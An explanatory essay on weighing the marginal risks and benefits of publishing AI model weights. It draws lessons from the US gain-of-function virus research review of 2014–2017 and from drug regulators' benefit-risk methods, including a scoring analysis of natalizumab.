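# Weighing the added risks and added benefits of releasing AI model weights

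## What a net assessment of an open release compares

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. The weights get their values in training, when the program processes a huge number of examples and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Most of what a model has learned is in its weights, so anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer effectively has the model.

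Training a model costs far more than running it once. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that Meta's Llama-2-70B cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train and 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives away what that money paid for.

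People who download the weights can run the model without the developer knowing. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, perhaps to improve its Swahili or to stop it refusing certain requests. They can shrink it, merge it with other models and share the result. Hardware limits who can do this. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. But users can rent such machines, and small models run on a personal computer. Most models with downloadable weights are "open-weight" rather than "open source", because their developers don't release the training data and code.

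Nobody can undo the publication of model weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete the files, which stops some casual users, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes as designed to evade control by any one party. Flaws are also harder to fix after publication. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can replace the model for everybody at once. With published weights, each user has to choose to install the new version, and Seger and colleagues point out that many have a reason not to, because a safety fix often removes something the old version would do.

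A developer who waits a month to release a model's weights loses a month of benefits but can still release them, whereas a release cannot be undone. The assessment therefore has to cover what others could turn the model into, as well as the model as it leaves the laboratory. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommends judging an open release by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning.

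### The alternatives to publishing

Developers have several options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model entirely private, and they can combine these options or move from one to another. Debates about openness often treat the two extremes as the only choices.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Everything, including releasing it later |
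| Hosted access | Customers, through an app or a programming interface | Watch for misuse, filter outputs, block users, replace or withdraw the model |
| Vetted access | Chosen researchers, auditors or companies | Choose who gets in; cut them off, unless they hold the weights themselves |
| Staged release | Chosen users first, wider groups later | Stop before the next stage if problems appear |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented | Publish better versions and advice |

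Hosted access also causes harm. Users find prompts that get round a hosted model's safeguards, and some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can also weaken the safeguards. For this reason, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* against assuming that a closed release is safe. A net assessment has to quantify, or at least judge, the harms of hosted access as well as those of open release.

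### The sum

A net assessment sets what a release adds in benefit against what it adds in harm:

**Net value = (benefit under release − benefit under the alternative) − (harm under release − harm under the alternative)**

The first bracket is the marginal benefit and the second is the marginal risk. Harm and benefit here are expected amounts, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The alternative has to be the same in both brackets.

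In an invented example with arbitrary units, openly releasing a model would bring benefits of 100 and harms of 30, while hosted access to the same model would bring benefits of 80 and harms of 5. Opening the weights therefore adds 20 in benefit and 25 in harm, for a net value of −5 relative to hosted access. The open release would still have a net benefit of 70 (100 − 30), compared with 75 for hosted access.

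A common error is to subtract the marginal risk from the whole benefit. That gives 100 − 25 = 75, which makes a release that was slightly worse than the alternative look excellent. The result is 80 units too high because it includes the benefit that people would have had from hosted access anyway. This calculation compares the benefits with a world that lacks the model, but the harms with a world that has it on a server. The error is easy to make in words. When NTIA asked for public comments in 2024, the software company Databricks wrote that "the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks". Perhaps Databricks meant the added benefits, but as written the sentence compares total benefits with marginal risks. Opponents of a release can make the opposite mistake by counting all 30 units of harm against it, including the 5 that hosted access would have caused.

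Even when the sum is done correctly, the result depends heavily on which alternative the release is compared with. Compared with no release, the same open release scores +70. That comparison might suit a university group that could never afford to run a public service, but not a company that already runs one. The alternative should also include other developers' models, since a similar open model already in circulation reduces both the added benefits and the added risks.

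Comparing each release with earlier ones can hide how much harm accumulates. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each makes possible 3 more units of harm than the one before. Each release looks minor, but together they add 30 units that nobody decided to accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and bad risk management, especially since published weights can't be withdrawn. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also objects that developers have no shared baseline and tend to measure themselves against their competitors.

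Marginal comparison became standard in 2024, largely through the work of Kapoor and colleagues and of NTIA. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to risk. NTIA's report to the US president, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, applied it to risks and benefits together. The report says that both are extremely difficult to measure, and it recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting those then available. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" on judging the risks of openness by marginal comparison.

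The consensus covered only half of a net assessment. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it gives no way to weigh marginal benefit against marginal risk and leaves out what is lost by not releasing. Where nobody can measure these quantities, people fall back on what they already care about. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that those involved tend to rely on the benefits or risks in their own priority area.

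### What people hope to gain

The usual case for open weights rests on six benefits. Each counts for less in a net assessment if people could get much of it by other means.

**Research access.** Researchers who study the internal workings of a model need to read and alter its weights, which they can't do through a chat window. Anyone who wants to repeat a result needs the same model to remain available, but commercial developers regularly retire theirs. Vetted access can meet part of this need, but only for researchers who pass the vetting. Weights alone are not always enough. Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing a model's bias to its source requires the training data, which few developers publish.

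**Outside scrutiny.** Open weights let auditors and journalists check a developer's claims without asking permission. Seger and colleagues think much of this scrutiny can be achieved more safely by giving privileged access to auditors the developer does not pick and by paying the public for reports of safety problems. That seems right for flaws a competent auditor would look for, but less convincing for flaws that are found only because someone unexpected went looking.

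Open release can increase competition because a small firm can build on a published model without paying to train it. NTIA expects this to bring more innovation, more consumer choice and lower prices, as open-source software has. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing power, on whom small firms still depend.

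A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep confidential records in-house. Ordinary hosted access is a poor substitute because it requires sending those records to someone else's servers. The hospital or bank can also keep the same version of an open-weight model for as long as it likes, while a hosted model may change without notice.

**Defensive tools.** Security teams can adapt an open model to search their own software for weaknesses or respond to an attack, without relying on a handful of providers. Attackers get the same model. Seger and colleagues draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on what each side would have had without it, and partly on how easily defenders can find and distribute fixes. Patches for ordinary software are usually quick to write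 and install. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would favour attackers more as models improve.

**Spread of power.** The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and will not do for its users. Open weights let other people make that decision and let communities adapt a model to a language or trade that its developer had no commercial reason to serve. Seger and colleagues suggest democratic oversight of developers as another way to spread power, but that oversight would first have to be set up, and a country that depends on a foreign company's servers may not want to wait.

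### What can go wrong

Most of the literature on harm concerns deliberate misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found seven recurring fears about open models: biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, voice-cloning scams, targeted phishing emails, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Published weights matter to all of these because a model learns to refuse requests through training, and people who have the weights can remove those refusals with further training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most users could not do this themselves, but one skilled group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else.

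The developer also can't monitor how people use an open model on their own computers. A company that hosts its model can notice an account asking suspicious questions, close it and keep a record for investigators. It can also mark the model's images or text as machine-made, but a person running the model at home can switch that marking off. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can use an open model to find weaknesses in other developers' similar closed models.

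Some harms are unintentional. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may unknowingly make it less safe. When thousands of products share one base model, they also share its flaws, including any that the developer has fixed in a later version that most of them never installed.

Evidence on how much of this harm openness *adds* is patchy. Kapoor and colleagues checked one published analysis for each of their seven fears and found six incomplete as assessments of marginal risk. In their own trial runs, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images and low for automated searches for software weaknesses. The second judgement dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker, and is too old to rely on now. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports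 that by July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### Where risk tolerance comes in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues write that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk, depending on the decision-maker's risk tolerance. For more capable models, they want developers to test before release, including for what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning the model. They present marginal risk as one approach among others, and note that it is complex to apply and can let small increases in risk accumulate. They compare "benefits" with "additional risk", but most of the benefits they list are ones that openness adds, so the comparison is closer to fair than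 the wording suggests.

Risk tolerance matters because an expected harm is an average. The 30 units of harm in the example might be steady, nearly certain harm from fraud and abuse, or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that does 3,000 units of harm. The formula gives −5 in both cases, and if the benefit of open release were 110 instead of 100, it would give +5 in both. A company might accept a release that scores +5 without much thought, while a government that would have to answer for the disaster could reasonably reject it.

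## The review of gain-of-function virus research, 2014 to 2017

Between 2014 and 2017 the US government formally tried to determine whether the benefits of gain-of-function research outweighed its risks, the worst of which was a pandemic. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, and the controversial ones make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do them mainly to learn how a natural strain might become dangerous. The government paid for a thousand-page analysis of the risks and benefits, but even with that analysis nobody could calculate the net benefit or harm.

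The dispute began when two teams made H5N1 bird flu able to pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam led one of the teams. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, first wanted the teams to publish their findings without the methods, as the bioethicist Selgelid (2016) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research*. The board later approved full publication of revised papers, which came out in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year during the dispute.

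In October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who were already funded to pause such experiments voluntarily. The pause was narrow. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, counted 18 affected projects among the more than 250 active projects on these viruses at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The government soon exempted 7 of the 18.

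### What Gryphon counted and what it described

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, to assess the risks and benefits. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study took eight months, but outsiders had much less time to check it. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained that he had less than a month to read a thousand pages, and he reviewed only the chapter on accidents.

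For accidents, Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and by the harm a global outbreak would do. It got the first number from fault trees, which are diagrams of how equipment and people can fail, and the other two from computer models of epidemics. It estimated that even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

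The weak point of Gryphon's analysis was its data on human error. Most laboratory accidents begin with an error, such as a spill or a badly fitted mask, but Gryphon found very little data on how often laboratory workers make them, so it borrowed error rates from other industries. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a set of slides on the study he led, concluded that this ruled out a rigorous estimate of absolute risk, meaning the actual chance of a pandemic. Gryphon could still estimate relative risk, meaning how many times riskier it is to work with a modified virus than with the natural one. If the borrowed error rate is ten times too high for both viruses, the mistake cancels out when one risk is divided by the other.

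But a ratio is not enough to decide whether to fund an experiment. A hundredfold increase matters little if the original risk was one in a trillion, and a great deal if it was one in a thousand. Casagrande thought relative figures could show whether a laboratory needed more precautions, but he accepted that they could not show whether the benefits were worth the risk, because nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable even from natural strains. He suspected that this lack of agreement caused much of the public dispute.

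Deliberate misuse was harder to assess than accidents. Gryphon looked at past malicious acts and at laboratory security to decide which threats were plausible, then modelled how much worse each would be with a modified virus. It calculated how often attacks would have to happen to match the risk from accidents, rather than predicting how often they would happen. For acts that secretly infect a member of the public, that rate was once every 50 to 200 years. This is a sensible way to handle an unknown probability, since readers can judge whether attacks would happen that often. Casagrande concluded from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety.

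Gryphon assessed the misuse of published findings more crudely. If methods for giving a virus a dangerous trait were already in print, it counted no remaining risk from that information. Thomas Inglesby rejected this at a January 2016 meeting whose slides make up NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), arguing that new work could produce new and easier methods. Gryphon's rule is the strictest form of marginal risk. It has the same weakness as comparing each AI model with the one before, because every publication makes the next one look harmless.

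Gryphon assessed the benefits qualitatively. According to Selgelid, Casagrande had told NSABB in September 2015 that there was too little data to quantify them. An experiment might contribute to a better vaccine years later, but only if other research succeeds, a manufacturer takes it up and health systems can deliver it. Gryphon collected the published arguments on both sides, contacted the people who had made them, interviewed researchers, and asked whether other kinds of research could provide each claimed benefit. In some cases it found no substitute. For example, Gryphon judged that experiments that help vaccine strains grow in quantity were the only way to improve vaccine production in the near term. For other aims, such as advice on which drugs to use against seasonal flu, alternative methods could also help.

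At the NSABB meeting, Inglesby objected that the vaccine-growth work had never worried people, and that including it made the whole class of experiments look safer and more useful than the dangerous ones were. He also pointed out that most of the people interviewed about benefits supported the research or worked at institutions that did, and that Gryphon judged risks over five years but benefits with no time limit. Daniel Jernigan, who ran the influenza division at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), complained instead that theoretical accidents seemed to carry more weight than the real toll of seasonal flu.

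Gryphon also used different baselines for risks and benefits. It compared the risks with those of work on natural strains, but compared the benefits with those of any other research, including computer modelling, which carries no risk of infection. It defended this choice on the grounds that many of the alternatives use natural strains. But when the alternative is a computer model, the added risk is the entire risk of the experiment, and a comparison with natural strains understates it.

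NSABB therefore had the risks as ratios and the benefits as written descriptions. No arithmetic can weigh a twentyfold increase in risk against a "unique" benefit to vaccine research. Scoring methods like those developed for drug regulators can put different kinds of effects on one scale, but only after someone decides how much to value each effect.

### Two estimates about 40 million times apart

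Before Gryphon began, Lipsitch and Inglesby had made their own rough estimate of absolute risk. They used US records for laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, which had 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models, such an infection had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

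For the death toll, they took the 24% to 38% of people whom past flu pandemics infected, a world population of 7 billion, and a death rate among the infected of 1% to 60%. They give the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million looks like a slip, because 24% of 7 billion, times 1%, is about 17 million, and only the larger number leads to their final answer:

**0.01% × 17 million ≈ 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year**

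**0.1% × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year**

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and invited others to challenge it. Fouchier (2015) did so six weeks later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same records but counted people instead of laboratories, which gave 70,000 person-years. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the yearly rate per person below 1 in 70,000. He then divided by 10 for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, by about 3 for vaccination, and by 5 for prompt antiviral drugs. For a facility with ten staff, this gives less than one infection in a million years.

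Fouchier also divided the 5% to 60% chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker should give off less virus, by another 100 because a quarantined worker would meet at most one person instead of about a hundred, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well in humans. He estimated that an infection with onward spread would occur less than once in 33 billion years.

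| Yearly risk for one laboratory | From general accident records | With Fouchier's adjustments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
| The infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Both happen | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million |

Fouchier also thought the death toll was unrealistic, but he gave no alternative figure. Multiplying his probability by 1.4 billion deaths still gives only about 0.04 expected deaths a year.

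The largest part of the gap comes from the chance of onward spread, particularly the two divisions by 100. These round numbers and the division by 10 for laboratory precautions together reduce the estimated risk by a factor of 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's method gives one event in about 330,000 years. He acknowledged that nobody knew how much safer his laboratory's precautions made it, and assumed a factor of at least 10.

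Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 and the quarantine factor of 100 arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Many laboratories in the accident records already vaccinated and treated their staff, so dividing by those protections counted them twice. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years also does not show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044, because by the usual statistical rule it could be as high as 3 in 2,044, close to the rate they had started with.

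Fouchier had a fair point that a general accident record is weak evidence about an unusually careful laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed better containment among the reasons their figure might be too high. But multiplying the effects of his safeguards is still hard to defend, because several of them can fail together. Quarantine and emergency drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine that cuts spread a hundredfold in the other nine reduces average spread only about ninefold. In three CDC accidents that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless, so the original laboratory's precautions no longer applied.

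The argument about ferrets affects the benefits as well as the risks, so a net assessment has to use the same assumption for both. If only a quarter of the strains from such experiments are dangerous to humans, as Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed, the risk falls to a quarter of their estimate. But health officials who use the results to decide which natural strains to worry about would then be wrong three times out of four. Selgelid cites the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall for the converse point that people who doubt the benefits because ferrets are not humans should doubt the risks as well.

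Selgelid hoped the commissioned study would help resolve the dispute over accident numbers. But Gryphon could estimate only relative risk, so it could not determine which absolute figure was more accurate.

### Selgelid's ethical analysis

Better measurement would not have been enough, in Selgelid's view. People would still have to decide how much scientific knowledge is worth for its own sake, how to compare deaths now with lives saved later, and how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves. He proposed judging each study on eight considerations:

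- the importance of the research question
- whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks
- whether safer research could do as well
- how manageable the risks are
- how fairly risks and benefits fall on different people
- whether the decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk
- the quality of the evidence
- acceptance by other countries

A study can do better or worse on each criterion, and none has a passing score. Selgelid wanted a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable rather than a sharp line. This approach gives reviewers good questions but no rule for judging a study that scores very well on importance and very badly on manageability.

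He used an invented example to show why attitudes to risk matter. Without the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. With it, better control measures cut the expected deaths from natural pandemics to 7 million, but accidents and misuse add 2.66 million. The total is 9.66 million, so a rule of minimising expected deaths favours the research. But some of the 2.66 million expected deaths come from a 0.06% chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 billion people.

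Raising that 0.06% to 0.08% would add 500,000 expected deaths and reverse the answer. The two published accident estimates were too far apart for anyone to tell 0.06% from 0.08%.

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It rules out the research whatever the exact percentage, because 2.5 billion deaths are worse than 100 million. Selgelid thought maximin was too cautious as a general rule because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and what people give up to avoid it. He also thought that minimising expected deaths could mean taking too much risk. He argued that in a democracy, the choice between the two rules should reflect how much risk the public wants to take.

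### From case-by-case review to a ban

In January 2016, NSABB's members discussed draft advice that singled out experiments likely to produce a virus that was highly transmissible, highly virulent and able to resist control measures. Under the draft, some research should not go ahead if its benefits do not justify its risks. The draft's funding criteria required the benefits to exceed the risks and the work to be ethically justifiable. Inglesby thought the criteria useful but insufficient, and asked who would decide whether a proposal met them. The board completed the final version, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), that May.

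The board advised the government to lift the pause once it had a system of oversight, and the Department of Health and Human Services lifted it in December 2017. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the department's framework set criteria for funding research that enhances a "potential pandemic pathogen", defined as one that is probably both highly virulent and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among humans. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. This left open Casagrande's earlier question of why the government should stop work on a new strain while paying for work on a natural one that poses more risk.

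Under the framework, reviewers weighed the risks against the benefits, and outsiders could not easily check how they did it. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) called for the government to publish its reviews in advance and for senior officials to sign off on approvals.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered NIH and other agencies to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and to write a stricter policy. The White House published the new policy in July 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, the government will no longer fund seven categories of experiment, including work that may make a pathogen more transmissible. Researchers in any field that might produce a seriously harmful agent must assess the risks and benefits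 before they apply for funding, and an independent board will review projects that may fall under the ban. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

Banning whole categories of research removes the need to weigh each experiment, but somebody still has to decide which experiments each category covers. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. 虎嗅网 reports that they remain paused. Lipsitch, who had argued for tighter rules for more than a decade, said the new policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general.

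### What carries over to AI weights

Virus research and open AI models are both dual-use. A finding that helps health officials recognise a dangerous strain may also help someone make one, and a model that finds software flaws will do so for anyone who runs it. In both fields, rare disasters can also account for most of the expected harm. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, one laboratory-year in 1,000 leads to a pandemic, and that one accounts for all of the expected deaths. A record without accidents is weak evidence against such a risk. Fouchier cited a decade of flu transmission studies with no recorded infections, but a laboratory with a 0.2% chance of an infection each year has a 98% chance of going ten years without one. The same applies to a few years of open-weight releases without a catastrophe.

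Lipsitch and Inglesby's method of assessing benefits also works well for model weights. They compared a programme of flu research that includes the risky experiments with one that spends the same money on something else. The prospect of unforeseen discoveries did not persuade them to favour the risky experiments, since the other research could produce such discoveries too. Similarly, customers with hosted access find new uses for a model, so a developer who expects open weights to lead to unforeseen uses can count only those that hosted access would not produce. However, cancelling an experiment frees money for safer research, while withholding a trained model's weights recovers none of the cost of training. Release therefore has to be compared with another form of access.

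The two cases differ most clearly in how much control a government has. The US government could halt much of the virus research because it was a major funder and only 18 projects were involved. It could not stop work that other countries paid for, and Gryphon thought as many as 70 laboratories might take up the research within 10 to 15 years. Companies pay for most leading AI models themselves, so withholding grants would not stop them. People can also run an open model on a rented computer, without the containment laboratory that the virus research required.

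Scientists can also stop an experiment halfway. The closest equivalent in AI is training and testing a model in private, which a developer can also stop. Publishing the weights is closer to publishing the ferret papers, the decision NSABB faced in 2012. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned that "once knowledge is published, it will be available forever", and concluded that an assessment has to consider both who could use it now and who might use it in future. Weights are easier to use than a paper because people can run a downloaded model without having to reproduce the work, as a paper's readers must.

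The accident figures are of little use for AI. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier could argue over a count of infections, but most of the feared harm from published weights depends on what people choose to do with them. Any estimate of deaths from AI-assisted bioweapons therefore needs a figure for how often people will attempt an attack, which Gryphon did not try to predict.

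## How drug regulators weigh benefits against harms

When a company applies to sell a new medicine, drug regulators face the same difficulty as NSABB because the benefits and risks come in different units. A drug may prevent disability in some patients and damage the liver in others. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Report of the CHMP working group on benefit-risk assessment models and methods* (2007) cites a directive that requires regulators to refuse a drug if its benefit-risk balance is unfavourable. The directive gives no formula for the balance. Regulators mostly set out the evidence in a structured table and then use their judgement, but researchers have also built scoring models that calculate the balance.

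### The FDA's grid and the EMA's effects table

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes its method in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Reviewers fill in a grid whose rows cover the condition, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, its risks and how to manage them, and the overall conclusion. They record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in the other. The FDA posts its reviews online after approval, according to Prometrika's *Benefit-Risk Assessments for New Drug and Biological Products*, so outsiders can see the reasoning.

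The first two rows establish the baseline. A risk of serious infection might be acceptable in a drug for a disabling disease that nothing else controls, but not in a drug for hay fever. Risk and its management share a row because the FDA can change the size of a risk. GMP Compliance's *FDA issues final Guidance on Benefit-Risk Assessment* lists warnings on the label, restricted-use programmes and further studies among the agency's options. In a draft of the guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA called some uncertainty at approval "inevitable".

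The EMA began looking for better assessment methods in 2008. Until then, people had said its assessments were a matter of personal judgement, according to EUPATI's *Benefit-risk evaluation at the time of approval*. One result was the effects table, which the agency describes in its *Benefit-risk methodology project work package 4 report*. The table lists every favourable and unfavourable effect that assessors think influences the balance. It defines each effect and gives its unit of measurement, such as the percentage of patients or the number of attacks per year, but does not add the effects up. In *EMA benefit/risk project*, a set of slides, Pignatti presented the table as a candidate for general use and left open when a scoring model would be worth the effort.

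### Natalizumab's withdrawal and return

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the insulation around nerves. Most patients have relapses, which are attacks of symptoms such as weakness or loss of vision, and many become disabled over the years. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, stops immune cells in the blood from entering the brain. Its main trial enrolled 942 patients and ran for a little over two years. Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) report in *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report* that 28% of patients on natalizumab had a relapse within two years, against 54% on placebo, and that disability worsened in 11%, against 23%.

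The FDA approved natalizumab in 2004. In 2005 its makers suspended sales because some patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection. The virus that causes PML is common and usually harmless, but it can destroy brain tissue in people with weakened immune systems. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* puts the death rate at 20%, with serious disability in 40% of survivors. There were three known cases. Two patients had multiple sclerosis and were also taking interferon, an older treatment. The third had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, and doctors had first attributed the death to a brain tumour. Researchers used these cases to estimate the risk of PML at 1 in 1,000 after about 18 months of treatment.

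Patients wanted the drug back, and in 2006 the FDA allowed it to return under restricted distribution. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could supply it, and only to enrolled patients. Doctors had to check these patients regularly for signs of infection. The European Union approved it the same year for patients whose disease was highly active despite interferon, or severe and getting worse quickly. Restricted distribution, a middle option between a ban and ordinary sale, gave the drug to people with a lot to gain and improved the chance of catching an infection early.

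The risk depended heavily on how long patients took natalizumab. By January 2010 doctors had confirmed 31 cases worldwide, 23 of them in patients who had taken the drug for more than two years. The EMA's committee reviewed the evidence and kept the drug on the market with stronger warnings. By May 2011 the estimated risk was 1.51 cases per 1,000 patients. That year the drug's European label began to list antibodies to the virus as a risk factor, which helped doctors identify the patients at highest risk.

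### How a scoring model works

Multi-criteria decision analysis turns an effects table into one score for each option. It has five steps:

1. Choose the effects that matter, without counting any of them twice.
2. Set a range for each effect, from worst to best, and score every option between 0 and 100 on that range.
3. Set the weights. Someone imagines an option that is at the worst end on every effect and picks the effect they would most want to move all the way to the best end. That swing gets 100 points. They then rate every other full swing against it, so a swing worth half as much gets 50.
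4. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
5. Change the weights and the data to see whether the same option still wins.

In the third step, called swing weighting, regulators consider how many infections and relapses are at stake, because nobody can say which matters more without knowing that. A weight therefore applies only to the range it was set for. If the range for infections widens from 5 per 1,000 patients to 50 per 1,000, the weight on infections has to go up.

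Here is an illustrative example with two invented drugs:

| Effect | Range, worst to best | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients free of relapses for two years | 40% to 80% | 70%, score 75 | 50%, score 25 |
| Serious infections per 1,000 patients | 5 to 0 | 4, score 20 | 1, score 80 |

Suppose a group of patients gives the relapse swing 60% of the total weight and the infection swing 40%.

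**Drug A: 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 20 = 53**

**Drug B: 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 80 = 47**

In every 1,000 patients, drug A keeps 200 more free of relapses than drug B but causes 3 more infections. Drug A is the better choice if avoiding one infection is worth less than keeping about 67 people free of relapses, and drug B is better if it is worth more. Under the first group's weights, avoiding one infection is worth keeping about 53 people free of relapses, so drug A scores higher. If another group weights the two swings equally, that number rises to 80, and drug B scores higher, by 52.5 to 47.5, even though the medical facts are the same.

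### PROTECT's model of natalizumab

Nixon and colleagues applied the method to natalizumab for PROTECT, a research partnership of regulators, universities and drug companies that the EMA coordinated. They were testing methods, not reviewing the regulators' decisions. Two representatives of the European Multiple-Sclerosis Platform, a patients' organisation, set the weights in September 2011. The researchers had asked them to think as a regulator acting for patients, but the representatives felt unable to do that and gave their own values.

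In the simpler of the study's two models, each effect's contribution is its weight times the difference in the share of patients affected. The first three columns below show the kind of information in an effects table, and the scoring model adds the last two.

| Effect over two years | Placebo, per 1,000 | Natalizumab, per 1,000 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relapse | 540 | 280 | 3.9 | +1.014 |
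| Worse disability | 230 | 110 | 5.6 | +0.672 |
| PML | 0 | 1.5 | 55.9 | −0.084 |
| Serious herpes infection | 70 | 80 | 6.7 | −0.067 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 40 | 50 | 11.2 | −0.112 |
| Infusion reactions | 180 | 236 | 2.8 | −0.157 |
| Allergic reactions | 40 | 90 | 1.1 | −0.055 |
| **Total** | | | | **+1.211** |

Natalizumab scores well above placebo. PML has more than half of the weight, but it reduces the total less than infusion reactions do because it is so rare. With these weights, PML would have to affect about 23 patients in 1,000, about 15 times the observed rate, to bring the total down to zero.

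But some of the weights are hard to believe. One case of PML, which kills a fifth of those who get it, counts as only about as bad as five abnormal liver tests, and lasting disability counts as only twice as bad as a reaction to an infusion. Nixon and colleagues noticed the second problem and traced it to their procedure, in which the representatives compared both disability and infusion reactions with PML but never with each other. People also struggle to picture very small risks, and patients may underrate a harm they have never experienced.

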